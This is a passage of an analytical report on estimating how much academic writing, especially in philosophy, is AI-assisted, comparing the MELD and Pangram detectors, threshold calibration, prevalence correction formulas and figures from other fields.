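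In the May version of their paper, Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only English text. They had not tested heavily edited mixtures of human and AI writing, or checked for differences between groups of writers, such as the higher false positive rates some researchers have reported for non-native English speakers. They also expected MELD to do worse if one threshold were used for different kinds of text. In the September version, they added that MELD's score is not the probability that AI wrote a text. None of their tests focused on philosophy papers, although they ran MELD on 5.9 million scientific texts to track AI use.

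### Two versions of MELD

The MELD that Li and colleagues released in May 2026 was a different, smaller model. According to the *MELD* model card, the documentation page that comes with it, the model has 396 million parameters and is "not a forensic tool". It averages the numbers for all the tokens before scoring, so it doesn't score individual tokens. For a long paper, it scores overlapping chunks and averages the results.

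This can reverse the verdict on a mixed paper. Suppose a paper has five chunks, and the May model gives 0.95 out of 1 to the one with an AI-written stretch and 0.02 to each of the others. The paper's score is then 0.21, which could well be below the threshold, while the September model could flag the same paper. This difference would not be visible in the MELD-eval results, because the May model caught 99.9% of those texts and the September model 99.7%.

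Noichl describes the September version of MELD, with Ettin-1B and the 48-dimensional space. But he couldn't get the official weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so he used a copy someone else had put online. This makes no difference if the copy is exact, but anyone who repeats the work should check, because two people can both use MELD and get different results if their weights differ.

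The settings file that comes with the weights should name the underlying model, so it is a quick way to tell the two versions apart. Scoring some of the public MELD-eval texts would then show whether the detection rate is close to the published 99.7%. Publishing a checksum, a short code calculated from the weights file, would also let others confirm that they have the same file.

### MELD or Pangram

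Pangram has the stronger record on false positives. Noichl cites the company's claim that Pangram flags one human text in 10,000, whereas he set MELD to accept one in 100. The independent results are consistent with the company's claim. One flag in 5,000 abstracts is twice the claimed rate, but a single flag could easily be chance. However, the low rate depends on counting only texts that Pangram labels "AI". Pangram also has a label for mixed texts, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a much higher false positive rate on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT when that label is counted too.

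A person facing an accusation should want the detector with the fewest false positives. But Noichl was estimating a total, and he writes that he was just as worried about missing AI-assisted papers as about flagging human ones. For that purpose, Pangram's advantage is less clear. As Desai and colleagues explain, it labels a text AI-assisted only once the AI editing passes a certain level, so it would miss some of the light polishing that Noichl wanted to include. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's documentation excludes AI translations and reference sections from the tool's scope and warns of errors in text taken from PDFs. Philosophy papers usually come as PDFs with long bibliographies, and some authors translate their work with AI.

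Price probably determined the choice of detector. Pangram charges 5 cents per 100 words, or $5 for a 10,000-word paper. At that rate, checking the roughly 12,000 papers in Noichl's chart would cost about $60,000, and checking the whole collection about $176,000. MELD is free, apart from the cost of a graphics processor powerful enough to run it.

Noichl also valued being able to see how MELD works and what it was trained on, and to keep copyrighted papers on machines he controls. MELD's openness also makes a count easier to reproduce, because a saved copy will give the same scores in ten years. Pangram retired version 3.3.2, which both Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno tested, on 30 September 2026, so a count made with that version would already be hard to reproduce.

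Two weeks after Noichl's post, Desai and colleagues reported a third option, which was to give general-purpose language models a text and short instructions and ask whether a human or an AI had written it. The best models matched Pangram. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, about a fourteenth of Pangram's price. If the cost rises in proportion to length, a 10,000-word paper would cost about 36 cents and Noichl's 12,000 papers about $4,300. But the papers would have to go to an outside company, which could withdraw the model at any time. These models also have trouble when a human supplies the ideas and a model writes, rewrites or polishes the prose. Even the most accurate one, Claude Fable 5.2, recognized such prose as AI only 81% of the time.

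MELD was a reasonable choice for a study like Noichl's, but its results would be worth checking against a second detector. Running Pangram on 200 randomly chosen papers that MELD had already scored would cost about $1,000. If the two detectors disagreed mainly about lightly flagged papers, the reason might be that they treat polishing differently. If Pangram found many fully AI-generated papers that MELD had missed, the 12% estimate would probably be too low.

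## Setting the threshold and correcting the count

Noichl set a separate threshold for each of his four sources. He scored each source's papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, and chose the threshold that 1% of the scores exceeded. He then applied that threshold to the source's later papers.

Suppose an archive has 1,000 papers from those two years, with a tenth-highest score of 1.4 and an eleventh-highest of 1.2. A threshold of 1.3 flags exactly ten papers, or 1%. A 2026 paper then counts as AI-assisted if it scores above 1.3. If Noichl counted stretches of text instead of whole papers, the steps are the same.

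Separate thresholds make sense because different kinds of human writing get different scores. Li and colleagues applied one stored threshold, meant to flag 1% of human texts, to nine kinds of writing. It flagged between 0.0% and 1.9% of the human texts in each kind. With a single threshold for all four sources, one archive could appear to contain more AI writing than another only because its authors write more formally.

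The method also fixes the starting point of the trend, because about 1% of a source's 2021 and 2022 papers will be above its threshold however accurate the detector is. A low count in those years is therefore no evidence that MELD works on philosophy, and any such evidence has to come from the later years.

### Why a survey can use a looser threshold

A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for accusing people. Among 12,000 papers by authors who had never used AI, it would produce about 120 false accusations. At Pangram's claimed rate, there would be about one. But Noichl was estimating a total, so missed papers mattered to him as much as false positives.

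There is also a statistical reason to accept 1%. A stricter threshold flags fewer human-written papers but misses more AI-assisted ones, probably starting with those that a model only polished. An investigator who knows that the detector flags 1% of human-written papers can easily subtract them from the total, even without knowing which papers they are. Adding back the missed papers requires knowing the detection rate, which is much harder to measure. The 1% threshold was also the stricter of the two that Noichl took from Li and colleagues' paper, which also reports results at 5%.

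### Correcting the flagged share

Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. AI-assisted papers make up a share *p* of the total, and the detector flags a fraction *s* of them. Human-written papers make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and it flags a fraction *f* of those. The flagged share *q* is therefore

q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + p(s − f).

Solving for the prevalence gives

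p = (q − f) / (s − f).

The numerator is the share of papers flagged minus the share the detector would flag if nobody used AI. Dividing by *s* − *f* allows for the AI-assisted papers that the detector misses. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to correct surveys made with imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%.

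The invented detector from the start of this report flagged 13.5% of 1,000 papers, with a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%. The correction gives (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10%, which is the true prevalence. At the higher threshold, it flagged 7.9%, with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 70%, and (7.9 − 1) / (70 − 1) is also 10%. If both rates are right, the threshold doesn't affect the corrected estimate, apart from chance variation.

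The table applies the formula to Noichl's 12% as if it were the share of papers flagged, although it is probably a share of text. The formula also works for text, but *f* and *s* would then have to be shares of human text and AI-assisted text.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Calculation | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 11 / 98.7 | 11.1% |
| 1% | 80% | 11 / 79 | 13.9% |
| 3% | 99.7% | 9 / 96.7 | 9.3% |
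| 3% | 80% | 9 / 77 | 11.7% |

Only the 12% is a measurement of recent philosophy. The 1% is true by design for the calibration papers but is an assumption for papers from 2026. The 99.7% comes from the short chatbot texts in MELD-eval, so using it for philosophy is a bigger assumption. If human-written philosophy scores higher than the human texts in that test, the 1% threshold for philosophy will be higher, and more AI-assisted papers will fall below it. The 3% and the 80% are plausible values to try.

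Some evidence suggests that detection rates can fall well below 99.7%. In the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, the share of text that MELD flagged dropped from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June. Li and colleagues suggest that newer models may write in a different style, though some authors may have used AI less. If authors were using AI as much as before and the false positive rate was still 1%, the detection rate must have fallen by more than a third. A similar loss in philosophy would raise the corrected figure to almost 18%.

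False positives could explain the whole 12% only if their rate had risen twelvefold since 2022. That is hard to believe, so at least some of the increase is almost certainly real. Smaller increases are much less certain. If the detector flagged 2% of papers in 2023, a false positive rate of 1% would imply a prevalence of about 1%, and a rate of 2% would imply zero. At 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which means at least one input is wrong.

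The same problem arose in a COVID-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, in April 2020. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the survey's early data. Of 3,330 volunteers, 50 tested positive (1.5%). The test had also given three positives among 371 samples known to be negative, a false positive rate of about 0.8%. The correction gives a prevalence of about 0.8%, but most of the methods in the paper gave ranges that included zero, because 371 samples were too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely.

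### When a journal has few calibration papers

The two journals in Noichl's collection have a similar problem. The collection has 196 papers from *Philosophers' Imprint*, and if the journal publishes at a steady pace, only about 65 of them date from 2021 and 2022.

If a journal has 60 calibration papers, the investigator can't flag exactly 1% of them, because flagging even one is 1.7%. If the investigator sets the threshold at the highest of the 60 scores, it flags none of them, and the measured false positive rate is zero. The next human-written paper still has a 1 in 61 chance (about 1.6%) of scoring above the threshold, because each of the 61 papers is equally likely to have the top score.

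That is an average over all the sets of 60 papers the journal might have supplied. The investigator has only one set, which may happen to contain no unusually AI-like papers. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that a method with the right error rate on average can still have a very different rate with one small set.

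Suppose that 4.9% of the journal's human-written papers would score above some level. The chance that all 60 calibration papers fall below that level is 0.951⁶⁰, or about 5%, so 4.9% is a 95% upper bound on the true false positive rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut used in drug safety that produces nearly the same answer. If none of *n* patients has a side effect, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 patients. The chance that the true false positive rate is above the intended 1% is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%.

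*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reproduces a general formula by Vladimir Vovk that we can use for larger samples. If the threshold is the (*k* + 1)th-highest score among *n* calibration papers, so that *k* papers score above it, the true false positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. The sample sizes below are rough guesses at how many papers from 2021 and 2022 each source could supply.

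| Source | Calibration papers | Flagged | Average true rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers' Imprint | 60 | 0 | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| *Ergo* | 125 | 1 | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| PhilSci-Archive | 1,500 | 15 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| PhilArchive | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Because nearly all the papers in Noichl's chart come from the archives, small calibration samples hardly affect the overall 12%, but they matter a great deal for a single journal's figure. If the detector flagged 12% of a journal's recent papers, the corrected prevalence would be 11.1% with a false positive rate of 1%, but 7.5% with a rate of 4.9%. Small counts also make a journal's figure uncertain. If four of about 35 papers published in a year are flagged, the rate is 11%, but chance alone gives a 95% range from roughly 5% to 26%.

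Cutting each of the 60 papers into five windows would produce 300 scores, but they would provide less information than scores from 300 separate papers. One author with an unusually AI-like style could account for all of the highest scores. Adding papers from before 2021 would be better, if the journal's style hasn't changed much. The investigator could also use a threshold set on an archive's papers, but the journal's papers may score differently.

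### Whether human writing still scores as it did in 2022

A large calibration sample doesn't help if human writing has changed since it was collected, because the stored threshold may no longer flag the intended share of human texts. Li and colleagues set a threshold to flag 1% of human texts, but it flagged 1.6% of those in their validation data, and 5.5% of those with at most 192 words.

These figures compare different collections of text, though, and don't track changes over time. Noichl also avoided much of the problem by calibrating on each source and excluding papers under 1,500 words. The result for short texts could still matter if he scored papers in windows, since the last window of a long paper may contain only a hundred words.

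Li and colleagues' study of arXiv papers is a better guide to change over time. They left out each year from 2016 to 2022 in turn, set the threshold on the other six, and applied it to the omitted year. It flagged between 0.86% and 1.64% of the text. Correcting Noichl's 12% with the highest of these rates gives 10.6%, so ordinary variation between years lowers the corrected estimate by about half a percentage point. But all seven years came before ChatGPT could have had much influence on how people write.

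Scores were already rising slowly before 2023. The typical section of an arXiv paper ranked at the 49th percentile of the baseline in 2019 and the 54th in 2022. At that pace it would have reached about the 61st by 2026, but it reached almost the 90th. The rise before 2023 barely changed the share of texts flagged, which stayed near 1%, because typical writing can become slightly more AI-like without pushing many more texts over a high threshold.

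A change in who writes the papers could raise the false positive rate even if nobody's style changed. Suppose MELD flags 5% of human-written papers by authors with a very formal style and 0.8% of those by everyone else. If the formal writers produced 5% of the papers in 2021 and 2022, the overall false positive rate would be about 1%. If they produced 25% in 2026, it would be 1.85%. A change in topics could also raise the rate, for example if papers on AI became more common and human writing about AI tended to score higher.

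Among arXiv authors, turnover can't be the main explanation for the increase. Li and colleagues compared earlier and later papers by 23,404 first authors who had published at least three times before 2023 and at least three times since. The later papers scored higher for 77% of them. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for philosophers, although PhilArchive has enough papers by the same people to attempt it.

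Changes in house style can also affect a detector's scores. When ICLR, a machine-learning conference, changed its review form between 2021 and 2022, MELD's scores for the reviews shifted up or down depending on the version of the detector. ChatGPT can't have been the cause, because it hadn't been released yet. Scores might shift similarly if a philosophy journal started asking authors for summaries or more section headings.

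Later revisions of archived papers would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. An author may post a paper in 2022 and replace it in 2025 with a version that ChatGPT has polished. If the archive still dates it to 2022, it could end up among the calibration papers. Suppose 50 of 10,000 calibration papers are like this and all get high scores. The threshold still flags 100 papers, but only 50 are human-written, so the true false positive rate is about 0.5%. The corrected prevalence is then 11.6% instead of 11.1%, and higher still if the stricter threshold causes MELD to miss more AI-assisted papers. Papers from December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

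On arXiv, revisions made little difference to the recent figures. MELD flagged 25.1% of the text in first versions from 2026, compared with 25.4% in the full collection. This is only partly reassuring for philosophy, because papers from 2026 have had little time to be revised, and the worry is mainly about papers from 2021 and 2022.

Philosophers may have picked up AI phrasing, and this is the hardest change to rule out. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day may start to write like a chatbot, and a detector could then flag a paper written without AI. The comparison of arXiv authors doesn't help here, because an author's scores would rise whether they imitated AI or used it. Imitation probably explains less than direct use, though this is a guess, because a writer can pick up a few common AI words without reproducing a model's style over long stretches of a paper. If imitation and the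 other changes together raised the false positive rate to 3%, the corrected estimate would be 9.3%.

### Checks that would strengthen the estimate

The easiest check would be for Noichl to set each threshold on papers from 2016 to 2020 and then see what percentage of papers from 2021 and 2022 exceed it. If about 1% do, that would show that the threshold holds for at least a year or two beyond the calibration period. If 2% or 3% do, that would be a reason to doubt the smaller increases.

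Estimating the false positive rate for 2026 requires recent papers known to be human-written. Some philosophers don't use language models and have dated drafts or a version history to support their word. If MELD flagged none of 300 such papers, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 1% on the false positive rate. Volunteers may not be typical, but their papers would at least have been written when AI prose was common.

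To estimate the detection rate, a researcher could take several hundred old philosophy papers and have current models polish, paraphrase, translate and expand them. MELD's scores for each version would show which uses it catches. The overall detection rate would depend on how common each use is. If 70% of AI-assisted papers were only polished, and MELD caught 60% of those and 98% of the rest, the overall rate would be 71.4%, and Noichl's 12% would correct to 15.6%.

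Checking a sample with Pangram would give another estimate of MELD's detection rate. Suppose Pangram flagged 40 of 400 randomly chosen papers from 2026, and MELD flagged 34 of those 40. This would suggest that MELD detects about 85% of the kind of AI writing that Pangram recognizes. Its rate for all AI-assisted papers would probably be lower, because both detectors may miss the same lightly edited ones.

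The corrected estimate should also come with an interval. Edwards and colleagues give a formula that combines the chance error in the survey with the chance error in the false positive and detection rates. In their HIV example, the false positive rate came from only 32 people without the virus, one of whom had tested positive. The estimate of 2.4% had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so it was compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. Suppose a philosophy survey had 1,500 papers from 2026 and 5,000 calibration papers. With a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 99.7%, the interval around an estimate of 11.1% would run from about 9.5% to 12.8%.

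If the count is by text, the calculation has to allow for the tendency of passages from the same paper to resemble each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in its analysis of reviews of scientific papers. It draws whole papers at random, with repeats allowed, then draws new values for the two error rates and applies the correction. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

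Such an interval accounts only for chance. It is valid only if the error rates measured on the test texts also hold for the surveyed texts, which is the weakest part of the argument when it is applied to philosophy. Until someone measures the rates on recent philosophy papers, publishing results for a range of plausible rates would be more informative. For a flagged share of 12%, false positive rates between 0.5% and 3% and detection rates between 60% and 99.7% give prevalences from 9.3% to 19.3%.

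## What the count found, beside counts from other fields

In Noichl's sample, the share of AI-like text rose after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026. Noichl concludes from this that philosophers make "substantial use of AI in their papers", and that it is "not uncommon" for AI-generated text to appear in decent journals. This report does not establish his results for individual years, journals and archives, or how readers responded to the post.

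The 12% supports the first conclusion much better than the second, since almost all the papers came from archives. To judge the second, we would need the results for *Ergo* and *Philosophers' Imprint* alone. Suppose the two journals published 100 papers in 2026 and MELD flagged five. One of the five would probably be a false positive, and people might have written some of the others and used a model only to polish them. Whether that would count as "not uncommon" is partly a matter of judgment.

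Noichl also warns that detectors may temporarily miss more of the text written with new language models. If MELD missed more AI-assisted text in 2026 for this reason, the true rise was steeper than his chart shows.

A rising count can also be an artifact of the detector's training data, as *The rising tide pt1* (2026), a blog post on AI detection in scientific preprints, explains. If developers trained a detector on papers from before ChatGPT, labelled as human, it might flag none of those papers because they were in its training data, but still flag some human-written papers from later years. This is probably a small problem for Noichl, because the scientific papers that MELD's developers had models rewrite for training all date from before 2021, when his sample begins. But they also trained MELD on public datasets, and some of those could contain philosophy papers from his calibration years.

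### The same detector on scientific papers

MELD's developers, Li and colleagues, addressed that problem in their own study of arXiv, the main preprint archive for physics, mathematics and computer science. They first removed 1.7 million papers that had contributed to MELD's training. They then divided the remaining 1.34 million into 5.7 million sections, such as introductions and conclusions, and flagged a section if it scored higher than 99% of comparable sections from 2016 to 2022.

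| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections flagged | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 23.0% | 25.4% |

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they took equal numbers of sections from each year and when they used looser thresholds of 5% and 10%. Their rise also begins just after ChatGPT's release, as Noichl's does. This makes it more likely that his rise is real, but doesn't independently confirm it, because both counts used MELD and would share its mistakes.

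The share of arXiv papers with at least one flagged section is somewhere between 25.4%, the share of sections flagged, and about 69%. The higher figure assumes that flags fall at random and that each paper has four sections, which is about the average for arXiv papers in the study. The actual share is lower because when MELD flags one section, it is about twice as likely as usual to flag another in the same paper.

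Li and colleagues estimated the chance that a section from 2026 would score higher than an older section from the same field, which would be 50% if nothing had changed. It was 83% in computer vision but 66% in theoretical high-energy physics. Conclusions, discussions and reviews of related work changed much more than methods, results and abstracts. Philosophy papers are mostly discussion, with hardly any methods or results, so if philosophers used AI just as scientists do, we might expect their papers to score higher. Noichl's figure is lower, so either philosophers use AI less or MELD misses more of their AI use.

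MELD also predicts what a model did to each flagged section. It predicted that most had been polished or paraphrased and that fewer than 2% had been generated from scratch. If the same were true of philosophy, almost all of Noichl's 12% would be human writing that a model had reworked, and less than 0.3% of philosophy's text would be generated from scratch.

I would not rely on that 2% even for science. MELD has only the finished text, so it must infer from style whether there was a human draft. Its predictions were right 95.6% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests, but the test texts came from the same mixture of sources as the training data. Only about 7% of the AI texts in their scientific training corpus were generated from scratch, which may bias MELD toward labelling any AI-like scientific prose as a rewrite. Philosophy adds a further difficulty, because an author who gives a model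 a page of notes and asks for a finished section is doing something between expansion and generation, and the result could get either label. Still, MELD produces these predictions along with its scores, so Noichl could report them for philosophy with little extra work.

### Are the archives filling up?

Noichl complains that AI-generated content is clogging up philosophy's preprint servers. The 12% is not evidence for this, because his chart shows only published papers and his complaint is about archived manuscripts in general. Submission figures would be evidence, and arXiv has them. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted arXiv submissions without analysing their wording.

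Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, no faster than they had for decades. From December 2025 to September 2026, they were 17% above that trend. Submissions in mathematics, excluding papers also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two thirds of that increase came from a larger number of authors, so a few very prolific people can't explain most of it.

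Together with Li and colleagues' figures, this suggests two stages. Between 2023 and 2025, AI-like wording spread quickly, but the number of papers outside computer science did not grow unusually fast. Many scientists were apparently using models on papers they would have written anyway. The extra papers came only after the release of models that could work through long tasks by themselves. The timing doesn't prove that those models caused the increase, but Contaldi's comparisons between fields make this more plausible. The increase was generally larger in theoretical fields than in experimental ones, which Contaldi connects with how much of the research consists of formal reasoning and writing.

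Philosophy consists of little besides writing, so I would be surprised if its archives contained no AI-generated text. Monthly submission counts from PhilArchive and PhilSci-Archive would settle the question better than a detector could.

Refereeing may keep out only some AI-assisted papers. Li and colleagues sorted submissions to the ICLR conference into ten groups by the MELD score of their abstracts. The acceptance rate was about the same in the first nine groups and lower in the tenth. Referees seem to have turned away some of the most AI-like papers, or perhaps those papers were just worse. *Ergo* rejects a much larger share of its submissions, so its referees could have a stronger effect.

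### Dissertations in science and in philosophy

Dissertations allow a check with a different detector. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, gathered records of about 226,000 people who received American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) between 2019 and May 2026. They ran Pangram on all the abstracts and used a random sample of complete dissertations to check that AI writing in an abstract indicates AI writing in the full text. They found no AI writing before 2023, but found some in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026.

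In *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界*, a Chinese-language report on the study, the journalist 李 (2026) gives the shares for the years in between as 1.7% in 2023 and 18.8% in 2025. The share in mathematics and computer science was 36%. Pangram classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated.

That 90% could be right even if MELD is also right in predicting that under 2% of flagged arXiv sections were generated from scratch. If a student writes an abstract and ChatGPT paraphrases every sentence, all the wording comes from the model, so Pangram may label the whole abstract as AI. MELD may correctly label the same abstract a paraphrase. We can't tell from either label whose ideas the abstract contains.

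Abstracts are convenient to test but can be a poor guide to the rest of a text. In Nyarko's count of leading law reviews, according to Leiter Reports, Pangram flagged 25 articles from 2026. Four had AI writing only in the abstract and nine had it only in the main text, so testing just the abstracts would have missed at least nine of the 25. Gross and colleagues address this problem well for STEM by sampling complete dissertations. A philosopher may use a model to write only the abstract, which is often the last part written and the one the writer likes least.

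Students from non-English-speaking countries used AI more, as did students in lower-ranked programmes. Gross and colleagues inferred students' origins from the country of their high school or first degree, which they had for only some of the graduates. Heavier use of AI is a better explanation for the difference by country than false positives. Some older detectors wrongly flagged a lot of writing by non-native speakers, but Pangram flagged essentially none of the many dissertations that students wrote in a second language before 2023.

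In finance, too, AI use was higher in lower-ranked journals and among authors from non-English-speaking countries, according to research described in Tech & Learning's *Academics Use AI To Write Papers Too, Says New Research*. If philosophers behave the same way, some of Noichl's 12% is translation and language correction. A journal with many such authors could then have a high rate even if few of them used a model to write their arguments.

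Authors' own disclosures would give a much lower figure than any detector. Fewer than 5% of the STEM dissertations filed in 2026 disclose AI use, while Pangram detected it in 29%. Economics has a similar gap. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) used language models to read the acknowledgments of 11,718 NBER working papers issued since 2018. The share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in twenty, whereas Goldsmith-Pinkham found a flagged passage in roughly a quarter of NBER papers. The two measures differ somewhat, since an author may disclose using AI for code that doesn't affect the prose. But a survey of acknowledgments in philosophy journals would probably find only a small part of the AI-assisted text.

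Weinberg asked Gross and colleagues to run a similar analysis of philosophy dissertations. They counted a dissertation if Pangram identified more than 2% of its abstract as AI-written. The share of dissertations counted was 1.3% in 2024, 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% so far in 2026. Weinberg points out that this is roughly a third of the STEM rate.

The 2026 figure is based on about a quarter of the philosophy dissertations expected that year. If that means 100 dissertations, 11 of them flagged, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 19%, and it covers only sampling error. Identifying the philosophy dissertations was also difficult. Searching the ProQuest database for "philosophy" in any subject field returned about 300% too many. Searching by department alone missed some departments almost entirely, and found only one dissertation from Stanford's in ten years. Missing departments would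 bias the result only if their students used AI more or less than others, which nobody has checked.

The 11.1% is close to Noichl's 12%, but this could easily be a coincidence, because the first is a share of abstracts by new PhDs and the second is probably a share of the text in published papers. The trend is more informative. Pangram hardly ever flags human writing, and it found a rise from about 1% to about 11% in two years, so false positives by MELD are a much less likely explanation for the rise in Noichl's chart.

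Dissertations may still be a poor guide to journals. 李 reports that among graduates with an American first degree, those with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to go into academia. If philosophy is similar, its future journal authors used AI somewhat less in their dissertations than their classmates did.

### Estimating the total from word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate how much text is AI-assisted without classifying individual papers. One method is to look for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. Dmitry Kobak, a data scientist at the University of Tübingen, and colleagues used it on biomedical abstracts.

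In an invented example, 2.0% of philosophy abstracts contained "delve", "intricate" or "underscore" in 2021, and 2.2% did in 2022. If that trend had continued, the share in 2024 would have been 2.6%, but the investigator finds 12.6%. The excess is 10 percentage points, so about one abstract in ten contains one of these words because of some change since 2022, and language models are the obvious candidate.

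If human writers haven't changed their habits, at least 10% of the abstracts are AI-assisted, because an AI-assisted abstract may contain none of the three words. If 60% of AI-assisted abstracts contain at least one, the word list is a crude detector with a 60% detection rate and a 2.6% false positive rate. The correction formula from the last section then puts the AI-assisted share at (12.6 − 2.6) / (60 − 2.6) = 17.4%.

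According to the blog post *New Study* (2025), Kobak and colleagues found that about one in seven biomedical abstracts from 2024 was probably written with AI help. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* gave an earlier, much rougher estimate that at least 60,000 papers might contain text from a language model.

The method's weakness is that marker words go out of fashion. "Delve" became rarer once people recognized it as a sign of AI writing, and Kobak suspects that authors now delete such words. If only 30% of AI-assisted abstracts in the example still contained one of the three words, the excess would fall from 10 points to under 5, even though just as many authors were using AI. A word list from 2024 would therefore work badly for philosophy in 2026.

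Weixin Liang and colleagues used a second method, first on conference reviews and then on scientific papers. They treated a collection of texts as a mixture of human and AI writing and estimated the proportion of each. This requires examples of both kinds, and AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes a common way to get them. Researchers took abstracts posted before November 2022 and had a language model rewrite each one, so they could compare word frequencies in the two versions.

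Call the AI share of the mixture α. If a word appears in a fraction *h* of human sentences and a fraction *a* of AI sentences, it should appear in (1 − α)*h* + α*a* of the mixture. Here are invented figures for two words:

| Word | Human sentences | AI sentences | Sentences in new papers | α from this word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crucial | 2% | 10% | 4% | 25% |
| moreover | 5% | 9% | 6.2% | 30% |

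Each word gives a slightly different estimate, so the investigator looks for the single value of α that makes all the observed counts most probable. With 10,000 new sentences and just these two words, that value is about 26%. This is closer to the estimate from "crucial", which separates human from AI writing better.

The same figures show why this method can't be used to accuse anyone of using AI. If α is 25%, 250 of the 2,500 AI sentences contain "crucial", and so do 150 of the 7,500 human sentences. More than a third of the sentences containing the word are therefore human.

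Applying a detection threshold to individual authors can produce misleading results. Contaldi describes a study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that scientists posted 24% to 89% more preprints after adopting language models. They dated each scientist's adoption from the first month in which an abstract crossed a detection threshold. Critics replied that at least one abstract is more likely to cross the threshold in a month when someone posts many, even if they are all human-written. This dating method produced an apparent rise in output even when the critics used placebo assignments.

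The mixture method also depends on the examples of AI writing. In the table, 10% of AI sentences contain "crucial". If authors have moved to a newer model that uses the word in 6% of sentences, the true α is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 50%, but the old examples give 25%. If human writers have picked up the word from chatbots, so that 3% of their sentences contain it, the true α is (4 − 3) / (10 − 3), or about 14%. Contaldi cites this kind of drift as a reason to count submissions instead.

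In early estimates from word frequencies, AI-modified text spread fastest in computer science and slowest in mathematics, but mathematics had the largest surge in submissions in 2026. Later studies are much larger. The journal-policy study that Price presented applied maximum likelihood, the same principle as choosing the most probable α, to 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025.

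Noichl's collection would be large enough to apply the word-count method to philosophy. An investigator could have several current models polish, paraphrase and translate the papers from 2021 and 2022, then fit a mixture of the original and AI-altered text to each later year. The words counted should reflect style rather than subject matter, or an increase in papers about chatbots would be mistaken for an increase in their use. Because the method doesn't use MELD's scores, a result near 12% would be independent evidence for that figure.

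### Why the results can't be ranked

The table compares Noichl's figure with those from other fields. It includes ICLR, a machine-learning conference. According to the organizers of NeurIPS, another conference in the field, Pangram identified only 1% of the papers ICLR accepted in 2026 as AI-generated.

| Source | Field | Unit | Method | Threshold | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noichl | Philosophy, mostly archived papers | Probably text | MELD | Flags 1% of papers from 2021–22 | 2026 | About 12% |
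| Li and colleagues | Science on arXiv | Sections | MELD | Flags 1% of sections from 2016–22 | Jan–July 2026 | 25.4% |
| Gross and colleagues | US STEM dissertations | Abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | Partly or wholly AI-written | Jan–May 2026 | 29% |
| Weinberg | US philosophy dissertations | Abstracts | Pangram 4.0 | Over 2% of text AI-written | Part of 2026 | 11.1% |
| Leiter Reports | Leading US law reviews | Articles | Pangram | Any AI-written text | 2026 | 15.2% |
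| Leiter Reports | Leading US law reviews | Words | Pangram | None | 2026 | 1.1% |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning (ICLR) | Accepted papers | Pangram | Identified as AI-generated | 2026 | 1% |
| Wallsten | Economics (NBER) | Papers | Authors' statements | None | 2026 | About 5% |
| *New Study* | Biomedicine | Abstracts | Excess words | None | 2024 | About 14% |

The last column of this table is not a reliable ranking of how much each field uses AI. ICLR's figure is only 1% because it counts papers that Pangram identified as AI-generated, and a paper with a few polished paragraphs would not qualify. It does not mean that machine-learning researchers hardly use AI, since MELD flagged a lot of text in arXiv's artificial intelligence section. Whether law professors appear to use AI more than philosophers depends on which of the two law review figures we choose.

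The errors also differ from row to row. About one percentage point of each MELD result is probably human writing. Pangram has almost no false positives, but it does not count light AI polishing. The biomedicine figure is two years older than the rest, and the flagged share on arXiv more than doubled between 2024 and 2026.

Two comparisons are closer to fair. Noichl used the same detector as Li and colleagues, with similar thresholds, and philosophy's rate was a little under half that of arXiv. Part of the gap may come from the units, because a partly AI-written section can count as flagged in full. The dissertation figures come from one team and both concern abstracts, although the Pangram versions differ. In that comparison, philosophy's rate was a little over a third of the STEM rate. Philosophers probably use AI in their writing less than scientists do, but both ratios are too imprecise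 to establish how much less.

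## Judging whether one particular paper is AI-written

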